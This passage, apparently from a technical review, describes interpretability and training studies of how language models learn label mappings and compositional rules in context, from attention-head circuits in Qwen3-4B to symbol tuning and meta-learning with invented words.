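Gao and Gao used these methods on the "foo" and "bar" task, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They measured the model's preference for the correct label by its margin:

margin = ln P(correct label) − ln P(other label).

The margin is in nats, so a margin of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other one.

An attention head computes a key and a value for every position. The key determines how much attention the position gets, and the value is the information the head copies from it. Gao and Gao found that at each label position, the value carries the label itself, "foo" or "bar", and the key carries the class of the sentence before the label.

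They separated the two with pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. One pair swaps "foo" and "bar" throughout. Another keeps the labels but replaces one of the demonstrated sentences with a sentence of the other class, so that "foo" now follows a complaint. A third pair, the control, replaces a sentence with another of the same class and length. The researchers then took the eight heads that distinguish the classes most sharply and moved only their keys or only their values at the label positions from one prompt to the other.

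| Change to the prompt | Full effect on the margin | Moving the eight heads' keys | Moving the eight heads' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" trade places | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence changes class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| One sentence changes, same class | +0.08 | at most 0.06 either way | at most 0.06 either way |

Exchanging the labels works through the values, and changing a sentence's class works through the keys. (Gao and Gao also report −2.35 nats for the keys in a whole band of layers, but their appendix lists that number for keys and values together, so the eight heads give a cleaner comparison.)

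The second row is strong evidence against blind copying. The change keeps the same labels in the same order, so a model that copied the latest or most common label would give the same answer. Instead, the odds in favour of the correct label fell by a factor of about 18. The third row suggests that the sentence's class matters but its exact wording does not. However, this result is an average over prompts, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The effect of changing a sentence's class was also much smaller in the other two models, at −0.33 nats in SmolLM3-3B and −0.23 in Llama-3.2-3B.

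The circuit (the set of components that together produce the answer) includes about 20 heads in the middle layers that write the classes into the label positions. About 90 heads in later layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, do the matching and copying. No single reader was necessary, but removing 20 of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.02 nats.

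Renaming the labels changes the values and leaves the keys alone, so the same matching process finds the new word and copies it.

The model still has simpler copying tendencies. The reader heads attend more to recent labels, while about two dozen other heads make the model less likely to choose whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao removed those other heads, the model favoured the most recent label. So an answer that looks unaffected by recency may come from two opposing tendencies that balance out.

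The model also did better when labels were repeated. With one demonstration per class, so that no label appeared twice, it found the right label about 20 per cent of the time. With two per class it succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time, and with six, 96 per cent. Sixteen early heads detect repeated labels, and their signal makes the reader heads attend to the labels instead of the start of the prompt. The model could still handle a label that appeared only once, as long as other labels repeated. A test that uses fictional words should therefore repeat at least some of them.

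To check whether they had found the whole mechanism, Gao and Gao kept only the identified heads at the end of the prompt and gave every other head values from a different prompt. With 189 heads kept, the model did at least as well as the intact one, whereas a random set of the same size failed. In an earlier, flawed version of the control, the substitute values came from the same sentences with another pair of label words, so they still contained the correct mapping. Fixing this changed the result for a smaller set of 79 heads from an apparent gain of 0.49 nats to a loss of 0.28.

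The mechanism works only for classes that the model already represents. The model never learned to label words by their third letter or by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote the class into the label positions by hand, accuracy on such a task rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

### When the labels are meaningful words

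With labels such as "animal", the answer reflects both the demonstrations and what the words mean. Gao and Gao separated the two influences by running each prompt with its natural labels and again with the labels exchanged. The demonstrations support the correct answer in both versions, while the meanings of the words support it only in the first. Hence

R = (natural margin + flipped margin) / 2
P = (natural margin − flipped margin) / 2,

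where R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P is the part that follows the words' meanings. In Qwen3-4B the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so R is about 2.9 and P about 2.5. The model barely prefers the demonstrated label when the labels are flipped, because the two influences almost cancel.

| Qwen3 model | Follows the demonstrations (R) | Follows the meanings (P) | Margin with flipped labels |
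|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Both influences grow with model size, but R grows faster, which may explain the earlier behavioural finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily. The smallest model already has the readers and the signal for repeated labels, so explaining the larger models' behaviour does not require a new mechanism. In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning multiplied both influences by about 2.5 and left their ratio almost unchanged.

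Replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary ones removes their meaning and also reduces what the demonstrations contribute. With "foo" and "bar" as labels on the same tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin was 1.62 nats, well below the 2.87 nats that the demonstrations contributed with natural labels. Gao and Gao found 110 additional heads that matter when the label is an ordinary word but hardly matter when it is arbitrary. If the effects of meaning and copying simply add up, about two thirds of the drop from 5.40 to 1.62 comes from losing the words' meanings and the rest from weaker copying. The drop after replacing output words can therefore overstate how much a model relied on their meaning.

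### A circuit for ABA and ABB

In the label task, a model can compare sentences by their meaning, but it can't do this in a task with arbitrary tokens. There, each example has three tokens, and the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). After "lamp river lamp" and "roof green roof", the model should complete "spoon cloud" with "spoon". An ordinary induction head can't produce this answer, because "spoon" and "cloud" do not appear in the earlier examples.

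Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama3-70B, which got 95 per cent of the answers right after two examples. They describe three stages:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, mark the third token of each example as a repeat of the first or of the second.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, use these marks to predict which role comes next, A or B.
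3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the token that has that role in the query and copy it.

The patching experiment uses two prompts with different rules but the same correct answer. The table shows one example and the query from each.

| Run | Example | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA prompt | lamp river lamp | spoon cloud | spoon |
| ABB prompt | river lamp lamp | cloud spoon | spoon |
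| ABA prompt with values from the ABB prompt | lamp river lamp | spoon cloud | cloud, if the values carry the rule |

If the patched heads carried only the token "lamp", nothing would change, because "lamp" is the third token in both examples. If they carried the answer, the model would still output "spoon". The model would shift towards "cloud", which is the answer to neither original prompt, only if the heads carried the rule. Yang and colleagues found this shift when they patched the heads of the first two stages. When they ablated the heads of any one stage, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead ablated the least important heads in the same layers as a control, the probability fell to zero only after they had removed almost all of the model's heads.

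The symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the scores for the two functions had a correlation of only 0.13. The outputs of the first two stages mainly reflected a token's role, but to a smaller extent they also reflected its identity.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examines how the same circuit develops as a prompt gains examples. Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 17 per cent of the time after one example and 99 per cent after ten. When Wessel moved the outputs of all three stages from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt, accuracy rose from 17 to 88 per cent. So the later parts of the model could already use the rule signal after one example, but the signal was too weak.

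The 88 per cent figure does not isolate the rule signal, because the two prompts shared tokens and the retrieval heads may have carried over the answer word. Patching only those heads raised accuracy to 67 per cent. A better test patches only the symbolic induction heads, using values from a prompt with entirely different tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, this gave 83 per cent accuracy on ABA, the same as with matching tokens. In Gemma 2-2B, it produced 69 per cent of the improvement that matching tokens did, and in Qwen 3-4B it produced 52 per cent.

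These results extend the renaming test to the model's internals. If the symbolic induction heads passed on only the rule, changing every token in the source prompt would not matter. It hardly mattered in Llama. In Gemma and Qwen, part of the benefit depended on particular words, which suggests the heads pass on some word-specific information along with the rule. Values from a prompt with matching tokens may also contain hints about the answer, so the share of the benefit that failed to transfer does not directly measure how closely the rule is tied to particular words.

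### Function vectors

Researchers can also extract a signal for a task, called a function vector, and add it to a prompt without examples. They compute it by combining the average outputs of selected heads over many prompts for that task. Yang and colleagues found that these heads are largely the same as the symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.82.

Wessel tested the connection by adding a function vector for the ABA rule to prompts such as "spoon cloud", which contain no examples. Gemma's accuracy rose from 1 to 86 per cent, while a random vector of the same size left it at 0.5 per cent. With the retrieval heads ablated, accuracy with the function vector was only 13 per cent, so turning the rule into a word still depended on those heads. The vector came from other prompts, so it could not have contained the answer. However, Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, so the experiment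 shows that the later stages can use a rule signal without example words, but not that the model normally produces one that strong.

Heads can also represent a task in a more word-like form. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated the outputs of heads into the words they made most likely. When the task was to give antonyms, some heads produced words such as "opposite" and "reverse" instead of the answer. On average, 73 per cent of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. The criterion was loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words fitted the task in at least 10 per cent of prompts. But patching the heads' outputs into prompts without a task description also restored part of the models' accuracy. This looks like task recognition, in which the examples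 lead the model to a task it can already name.

### The same answers from different mechanisms

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on ABA and ABB to control which shortcuts were available. In one training set, every token could take either role. In another, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a model could succeed by remembering each token's role. Models trained on either set scored close to 100 per cent on tests that resembled their training data.

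To tell them apart, Li and Webb replaced the average internal signal for one role with the signal for the other at the third token of the example. This made models from the first group give the opposite rule's answer 98 per cent of the time, but almost never changed which rule models from the second group followed. A behavioural test that reversed the tokens' usual roles could also expose the shortcut. Models trained on the biased data with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test. Models with larger vocabularies passed even after fully biased training, so a shortcut in the data does not always become the model's only strategy.

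Their models also applied the rule using a different circuit from Llama3-70B's. They had symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds of head. Instead, they gradually transformed the stored query tokens so that the right one ended up where the model reads out its answer.

### When no symbol has a fixed meaning

*In-Context Algebra* goes further by giving every symbol a new meaning in every training sequence. The sequences contain facts about finite groups, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, as when adding hours on a clock. One prompt includes "dc = c" and "dp = p" and ends with "dp =". The model can get the answer p by copying it from the second fact, or by using the first to infer that d is the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition.

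To separate copying from rule use, the researchers removed facts that the model could copy. When the prompt contained neither the queried fact nor its reverse ("pd" for "dp"), a four-layer transformer still reached nearly perfect accuracy. Its accuracy fell to about 60 per cent when it had to combine several facts using associativity, the rule that (xy)z equals x(yz).

Patching traced most of the copying to a single head. Moving this head's output from a prompt with a matching fact into one without raised the probability of the answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. If only the reversed fact was present, the head copied the answer from that, even in groups where the order of the elements matters and the copied answer can be wrong.

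The copying head also helps the model apply the identity rule. Another head makes both symbols in the query more likely, and then the copying head suppresses the identity element, which leaves the correct answer. Labelling a head as a copier or a rule-follower can therefore be misleading. A third mechanism in the same model collects the symbols that belong to the same group and eliminates those that would make two different products equal.

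During training, copying appeared before the identity and elimination mechanisms became reliable, and it remained useful afterwards. With 200 facts in a prompt, the model could answer about 90 per cent of the queries by copying, so overall accuracy on such prompts would be a poor measure of whether it had learned anything else. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn rules for symbols without fixed meanings, but the model's training made such rules necessary. Ordinary text does not require them, because most words keep roughly the same meaning from one passage to the next.

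### Output formats spread over many positions

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that a model does not keep its record of the task in one place when the prompt contains demonstrations of a competing task. They tried to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct switch tasks, for instance from repeating a word to writing it in capitals. A simple classifier could identify the task perfectly from the internal values at the last token of the demonstrations, but replacing those values with ones from the other task, at any of the model's 28 layers, never made it switch.

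Replacing the layer 8 values at all the demonstrated outputs made the model switch 94 per cent of the time for that pair of tasks. Replacing the values at the inputs as well raised this to 96 per cent, while replacing only those at the inputs had no effect. But across 56 pairs of tasks, replacing the values at the outputs worked only 16.7 per cent of the time on average.

The failure at one position does not contradict Wessel's success with function vectors. Wessel's prompts contained no examples and the added signal was very strong, whereas in Cheng and Zhang's experiment the other demonstrations still supported the old task. This redundancy is like that of two heads that do the same job. Replacing every demonstrated output comes close to swapping the demonstrations, so its success is less surprising than the failures.

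Those failures depended heavily on format. Patching could not make the model add or drop the full stop after a word in capitals, or switch between "5" and "five" as answers to the same counting task. But when the labels in a sentiment task changed from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad", the switch still worked 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template for the output, such as "one word" or "a word, a separator and a word", across the demonstrated outputs.

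The exact positions of the values seem to matter less than the paper's conclusion implies. The text reports that placing the values in shuffled positions, as a control, had no effect, but the table gives a success rate of 55 per cent for the same pair of tasks, compared with 95 per cent in the right positions.

If format is separate from the words themselves, replacing the output words should leave the format largely intact, as long as the new words have the same length in tokens. "Good" and "bad" are familiar single tokens, like the words they replaced. Random strings such as KXSKRS take several tokens, so using them changes the format as well as the words.

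### From one word to a logical form

Most of the pretrained models in these studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most answers are a single token or a short word. None of the studies follows a model as it writes a nested logical form, where it must also decide when to open and close brackets and can copy tokens it has already written. A circuit that picks the right label may be part of that process, but nobody has shown that it is.

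Researchers cannot look inside code-davinci-002 to explain why it left out "in the house" in the CoFe example with fictional words, but they could give the same prompt to an open model that makes the same mistake. The error is one wrong choice after "KXSKRS ( ZY ( VYVA ,", where the model writes UECQ, the word for "tray", instead of ES, the word for "in". The margin between the two words at that point would measure the mistake, as it does for "foo" and "bar".

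The researchers could then ablate the heads that attend to the earlier "ZY ( VYVA ,", which comes before a single noun in one of the demonstrations. If the margin moved towards ES, and ablating random heads in the same layers had no such effect, copying would be a likely cause of the missing phrase. A second experiment could patch in values from the query without "in the house" to find where the model records that the phrase is present. Repeating both experiments with ordinary output words would show whether replacing those words strengthened the copying or weakened the record of the phrase.

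## Training and prompting models to follow the mapping

Training shapes the circuits inside a model, so different training might remove its dependence on familiar output words. If a model with the same architecture handles new output words well after a change in training or prompt, the architecture was not the obstacle. This result is weaker evidence of how the model worked before the change, because training can either add a new strategy or strengthen an old one. The improvement also has to carry over to words or tasks not included in the training.

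### Training on arbitrary labels

In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, researchers at Google built the symbol-tuning data from 22 classification datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the class labels in each prompt with symbols drawn at random from about 30,000 numbers, letter strings and words, so that only the demonstrations showed what the task was. They then tested the models on 11 datasets that had not been used in symbol tuning or the earlier instruction tuning. Tests with arbitrary labels used symbols that had not appeared in symbol tuning.

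The table shows average accuracy before and after symbol tuning for Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. Guessing would score 42.4 per cent.

| Parameters | Usual labels, with instructions | Usual labels only | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
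| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The difference in a model's score between usual and arbitrary labels indicates how much it depends on the label words. With instructions in the prompt, symbol tuning narrowed this gap from 17.3 to 4.1 points in the 62-billion-parameter model and from 11.5 to 4.4 points in the largest. The gap vanished in the smallest model, but partly because that model got worse with the usual labels. Without instructions, the largest model still scored 15.2 points higher with the usual labels, although those labels also reveal the task.

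Flipped labels are a stricter test of transfer, because symbol tuning never included them. Before symbol tuning, all the models scored far below chance on the flipped answers. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points in the smallest model and by about 34 in the other two, but only to roughly chance. The tuned models clearly beat chance on some datasets, including one about telling subjective sentences from objective ones. On average, symbol tuning cancelled the models' bias toward the labels' old meanings but did not make them follow the new ones reliably.

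When the researchers combined symbol tuning with ordinary instruction tuning, a 16 per cent share of symbol data was enough to produce most of the gain on arbitrary labels, but the models' ability to follow flipped labels kept improving as the share rose. Symbol tuning on only one or two datasets made models worse with the usual labels.

Symbol tuning also helped with some answers longer than a label. In one set of tasks, the model had to work out a function on lists of numbers, such as removing the last element, from four demonstrations. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points in the smallest model and 3.6 in the largest, although symbol tuning had used only natural language classification. The numbers in these answers keep their usual meaning, so the result shows that the models got better at learning new mappings, but not that they got better at using new output words.

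### Choosing demonstrations that share the query's reasoning

Štefánik, Kadlčík and Sojka (2024), in *Concept-aware Data Construction Improves In-context Learning of Language Models*, kept the labels unchanged but changed which demonstrations the model saw in training. Every demonstration required the same kind of reasoning as the query, such as selecting items, grouping them and then identifying a property. The program chose from 20 candidates that met this condition, repeatedly adding the one that made the model least likely to give the right answer. This kept the prompt from filling with near copies of the query. They trained models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters on just two question-answering datasets, one of them synthetic.

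Štefánik and colleagues tested transfer on 14 reasoning patterns that the training had not included. They measured how much accuracy improved when the demonstrations shared the query's pattern instead of being random. Compared with models trained on random demonstrations, the improvement was about twice as large for the smaller model and four times as large for the bigger one.

They then replaced the labels of eight classification tasks with nonsense words and, in a separate test, flipped the original labels. With nonsense labels, the concept-aware models lost much less accuracy than models trained on as many as 1,836 tasks. Models trained on the same synthetic data with random demonstrations also lost fairly little accuracy, so the choice of demonstrations explains only part of the advantage. With flipped labels, the smaller concept-aware model relied on the labels' meanings about as much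 as the models trained on random demonstrations.

The smaller concept-aware model also had little accuracy to lose, since it scored only 50 to 54 per cent on five two-answer tasks from the same collection with ordinary labels and three demonstrations. Štefánik and colleagues have firmer evidence from 60 other tasks. The smaller model did significantly better than its randomly trained counterpart on 41 of them, and the larger model did significantly better than its own counterpart on 45. Those gains are evidence of better task learning in general, not of independence from label words.

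### Changing what the words mean in every training example

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks, so that it learns how to learn a new one from examples. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) applied this method to the made-up instructions and coloured circles of the human experiments. Each training task had its own randomly generated grammar. The network, a standard transformer, received several instructions with their outputs and had to produce the output for a new instruction. Remembering that "dax" meant red in one task didn't help, because the word could mean something else in the next.

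There is a simple reason why such training should produce a model that passes the renaming test. Suppose every renaming r of the output words is equally common in training. The demonstrations D, query x and answer y are then exactly as likely to occur as the renamed demonstrations rD with the same query and the answer r(y). The best possible predictor for this training data must therefore satisfy

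P(r(y) | rD, x) = P(y | D, x),

which is the renaming formula written with probabilities. A real network only approximates the best predictor, and the argument covers only tasks like those in training.

With its weights frozen, the network from Lake and Baroni's best training run answered every test query correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When they sampled from the network's probability distribution over answers, it was right 82.4 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. The resemblance was partly deliberate, because the training answers included typical human mistakes at about the rate people make them. As a control, Lake and Baroni trained a version on queries that always repeated one of the demonstrations, so it could answer by copying. This version predicted people's answers far less well.

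They also used the method on SCAN and COGS, by exchanging the meanings of existing words from one training task to the next. Error rates fell below 1 per cent on tests of new words and word combinations, such as SCAN's "jump" test. The tests left out new sentence structures, so these results don't extend to them.

*Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Han and Padó, 2024) separates the effect of shuffling the output words from that of learning from a sequence of examples. Han and Padó trained small transformers from scratch on random sequences of input-output pairs, so that earlier pairs could help with later ones. In one version for SCAN, they also swapped the output words differently in each sequence, so "jump" might produce RUN in one and WALK in the next. The table gives exact-match accuracy on SCAN's three maximum compound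 divergence splits and on COGS.

| Training | SCAN 1 | SCAN 2 | SCAN 3 | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example at a time | 21.8 | 25.6 | 19.7 | 51.9 |
| Sequences of examples | 60.4 | 53.3 | 50.7 | 75.7 |
| Sequences with shuffled output words | 71.2 | 74.8 | 38.7 | not tried |

Most of the improvement came from the sequences themselves. Shuffling helped on two splits and hurt on the third. It made a clearer difference when Han and Padó took the demonstrations from SCAN's test set, which contained combinations new to the model. In every split, the models trained with shuffling did better with at least some numbers of these new demonstrations, while the models trained without it showed no clear benefit on the two harder splits. Han and Padó conclude that the chance to memorise fixed word meanings competes with learning from the prompt. They did not shuffle COGS because its 871-word vocabulary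 is too large for a few examples to cover.

Models may not need specialised training to learn compositionally from a prompt. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that this ability can result from meta-learning, but also appears in large language models trained on ordinary text. One suggestion is that some passages in that text reward combining new concepts, which would make ordinary training a weak form of meta-learning.

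### A small trained model against large general ones

*Compositional-ARC* (2025) applies the same method to pictures on a ten-by-ten grid. Each puzzle has three hidden rules, which link an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a certain neighbour to three changes, such as a rotation, a move to the right and an extension to the left. The model sees 12 examples in which one or two rules apply, then must draw the result for an object to which all three apply. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, and the combinations of changes in the test never occurred in training.

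In an easier version of the task, the model sees three examples of the full combination instead. The table shows the percentage of grids with every cell right.

| Model | Full combination shown | Only parts and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning setting | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| 8-billion-parameter puzzle specialist | 95.7 | 0.7 |
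| The same specialist, fine-tuned on each test puzzle's examples | not tried | 78.2 |
| 5.7-million-parameter meta-trained model | 99.9 | 78.3 |

The small model had been trained on nearly 83,000 puzzles of this kind, while the general models had only the prompt. Its training also covered which rules were possible and that they combine, which left far fewer possible explanations of the 12 examples. The comparison therefore shows how much relevant training helps, not that small models are better at composition in general. The general models are also all older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

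The specialist's two scores are better evidence about architecture, because fine-tuning on the test puzzle's examples raised its accuracy from 0.7 to 78.2 per cent without changing the network's design. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the improvement is not in-context learning.

In *Compositional-ARC*, practice at copying helped the small model compose rules. During training, the model had a second task of reproducing the output of each example it had been shown. When the researchers removed this task, average accuracy over four ways of dividing the data fell from 86.7 to 69.1 per cent. Leaving out the examples with two rules lowered it much more, to 21.0 per cent. Without seeing pairs, the model could rarely get from single rules to a combination of three.

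### Training that encourages or discourages blind copying

Putting demonstrations into the training data can make a model less accurate on questions that need new program templates. Levy and colleagues fine-tuned T5 with three demonstrations in each prompt and tested it on such questions about US geography. Without demonstrations, it scored 83.8 per cent. When they always chose the demonstrations most similar to the query, it scored 54.7 per cent. On questions with familiar templates, the same change lowered the score by less than two points. The model had learned to copy large pieces of the demonstrated programs, which fails when a question requires a new combination. Levy and colleagues call this *over-copying*.

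The score rose to 85.9 per cent when the training demonstrations were chosen at random, as long as together they contained the symbols of the target program. Because of memory limits, Levy and colleagues included only the programs in these demonstrations, not the questions. The model therefore had no pairs from which to infer a mapping, which may have encouraged copying, although they report that including the questions made no difference in preliminary tests.

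*Contrast Matters* measures blind copying directly with a copy score. For each query, the researchers write a paraphrase and put it among unrelated demonstrations. They then shuffle the outputs so that none stands beside its own input. With three demonstrations in a translation task, the prompt might look like this:

| Demonstrated input | Output beside it |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence A | correct translation of the query |
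| Paraphrase of the query | translation of sentence B |
| Unrelated sentence B | translation of sentence A |

A model that matches inputs should use the output beside the paraphrase, here the translation of sentence B, even though it is wrong. The copy score is the similarity between the model's answer and the closest of the other outputs, averaged over queries:

copy score = average of max over i ≠ p of similarity(answer, output i),

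where p is the position of the paraphrase. The similarity measure, BLEU, counts shared sequences of words.

One of those other outputs is the correct translation of the query, so a model that ignores the demonstrations and translates well will get a high copy score. This flaw makes the score a poor absolute measure of copying. It probably does not explain the main result, because models trained on the most similar examples had higher copy scores but weaker signs of having learned the task in their weights.

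To reduce copying, *Contrast Matters* varies how closely the training demonstrations resemble the query. Half the prompts contain random examples, a quarter contain only the most similar ones, and the last quarter mix one similar example with random ones. In a tenth of the prompts in the first two groups, a paraphrase of the query with its correct output replaces one example. The copy score fell during training with this mixture but stayed higher with similar examples alone. The difference was mild in ordinary translation data, where many queries have no close match.

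In one English-Tamil prompt, the query was a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report. The model trained on similar examples repeated, word for word, the prompt's example translation of a sentence about a fire at an Iraqi prison. The two sentences had only Iraq in common. The model trained on the mixture translated the query, but inaccurately.

The mixture was among the best methods on translation, database queries and semantic parsing, whether or not the prompt contained a close match. The contrast may not need to exist within a single prompt, because alternating random prompts with similar ones worked equally well in a follow-up comparison without paraphrases. These experiments show that training can reduce blind copying in structured answers, but because none of them replaced the output words, they don't show that a trained model would do equally well with different ones.

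### Changing only the prompt

Any gain from a better prompt comes from abilities the model already had. Levy and colleagues wanted demonstrations that covered the structures in the correct program, which isn't known in advance. They had a fine-tuned T5 predict the program, then looked for demonstrations containing parts of that prediction. On one set of calendar requests, code-davinci-002 was 50.3 per cent accurate with the 24 most similar demonstrations and 73.5 per cent accurate with 24 diverse ones. On geography questions, four diverse demonstrations did about as well as 24 similar ones.

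The method fails if the first guess is bad. When the training data contained no requests that combined the two subjects in the test, T5 got none right, and prompts built from its guesses scored 0.3 per cent. Prompts with demonstrations chosen only to cover the words of the request scored 35.3 per cent.

More demonstrations of the necessary skills do not always help. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) marked each skill with an arbitrary symbol. A star means that each word should be replaced with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign means that the words should be swapped, so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The query "* Rich Humble #" requires both skills, so the answer is "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each skill on its own and a few examples of the skills combined.

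Adding examples of the single skills usually lowered accuracy on the combination. Llama-13B lost 7.5 points on average when the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and more examples of an operation made that mistake more likely. This resembles the effect of repetition, except that the model repeats an operation rather than a word.

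Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps. Every example became a three-step sequence with question marks for whatever was missing:

| Example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites only | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand | ??? |
| Swap only | ??? | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Rich Humble # | Poor Proud # | Proud Poor |

Average accuracy across the 12 models and nine tasks was 63.6 per cent with plain examples, 66.7 per cent when only the combined examples showed the intermediate step, and 73.4 per cent when all examples used the labelled layout. The labelled layout gave the best result for ten of the models. Like least-to-most prompting, it requires someone who already knows how to break the task into steps.

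The mathematics shows why that information is valuable. Suppose each of T steps uses one of H possible skills. A learner that treats the combination as a single rule has to choose among H^T possibilities, and for an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

(T ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples of the combination. If the learner knows which step each example belongs to, it can identify the skills separately. The sufficient number for each step is then

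(ln H + ln(T/δ)) / ε,

provided any two skills give different answers on more than a share ε of inputs. With 100 possible skills, five steps and δ = 0.05, the numerators are about 26 and 9. Liu and colleagues prove these bounds for an ideal learner, so they show what the examples make possible rather than what a language model will do.

### Reasoning models and invented words

Models that reason at length before answering might construct the lexicon step by step, but the published tests only partly address this question. McPheat and colleagues tested the reasoning model o4-mini on their spatial problems. Each of the five demonstrations gave a story in nonsense words followed by its English equivalent, and together they covered the whole nonsense vocabulary.

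| Steps in the problem | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 37 | 99 | 51 |
| 2 | 60 | 14 | 83 | 38 |
| 5 | 29 | 14 | 65 | 34 |

The reasoning model, o4-mini, did better in both languages but still lost about half its accuracy with the nonsense words. The loss was already that large on one-step problems, so long chains of reasoning were not the main difficulty. However, the nonsense words were in the input, and o4-mini is an old model as of late 2026.

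*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) sets translation tasks with invented rules for vocabulary, word forms and word order. One version limits how far a model can succeed by reusing letters from the prompt. The main prediction is that the models' answers will be much closer to the correct ones than matched random strings are. That would be evidence against simple repetition, but an answer can be that close and still have the wrong structure. No published test appears to require a current reasoning model to infer a new output vocabulary from demonstrations and write exactly correct structured answers in it.

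### Labels or structured outputs

Some remedies have more direct evidence than others that they make pretrained language models depend less on output words, but that evidence covers only labels. Researchers have tried the other remedies on longer answers, but mostly with the usual words.

| Remedy | Structured outputs tested | Output words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol tuning | lists of numbers and binary strings | labels only |
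| Concept-aware training | none with replaced words | labels only |
| Meta-learning, Lake and Baroni | action sequences and logical forms | yes, between training tasks |
| Meta-learning, Han and Padó | action sequences, logical forms and database queries | yes, in training on SCAN |
| Meta-learning, *Compositional-ARC* | grids | no words, but the rules change |
| Contrasting examples in fine-tuning | translations, database queries and semantic parsing | no |
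| Diverse demonstrations | programs | no |
| Labelled steps | short word sequences | no |

Small transformers trained on changing word meanings show that the architecture can support both new output words and new combinations, but the same training might not fix a large pretrained model, which starts with strong associations between words and meanings. To find out, researchers could fine-tune an open model on logical forms whose output words change in every prompt, then test it on CoFe with fictional words it has never seen. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same sentences with ordinary output words, would show how much of any gain came from practice with logical forms.
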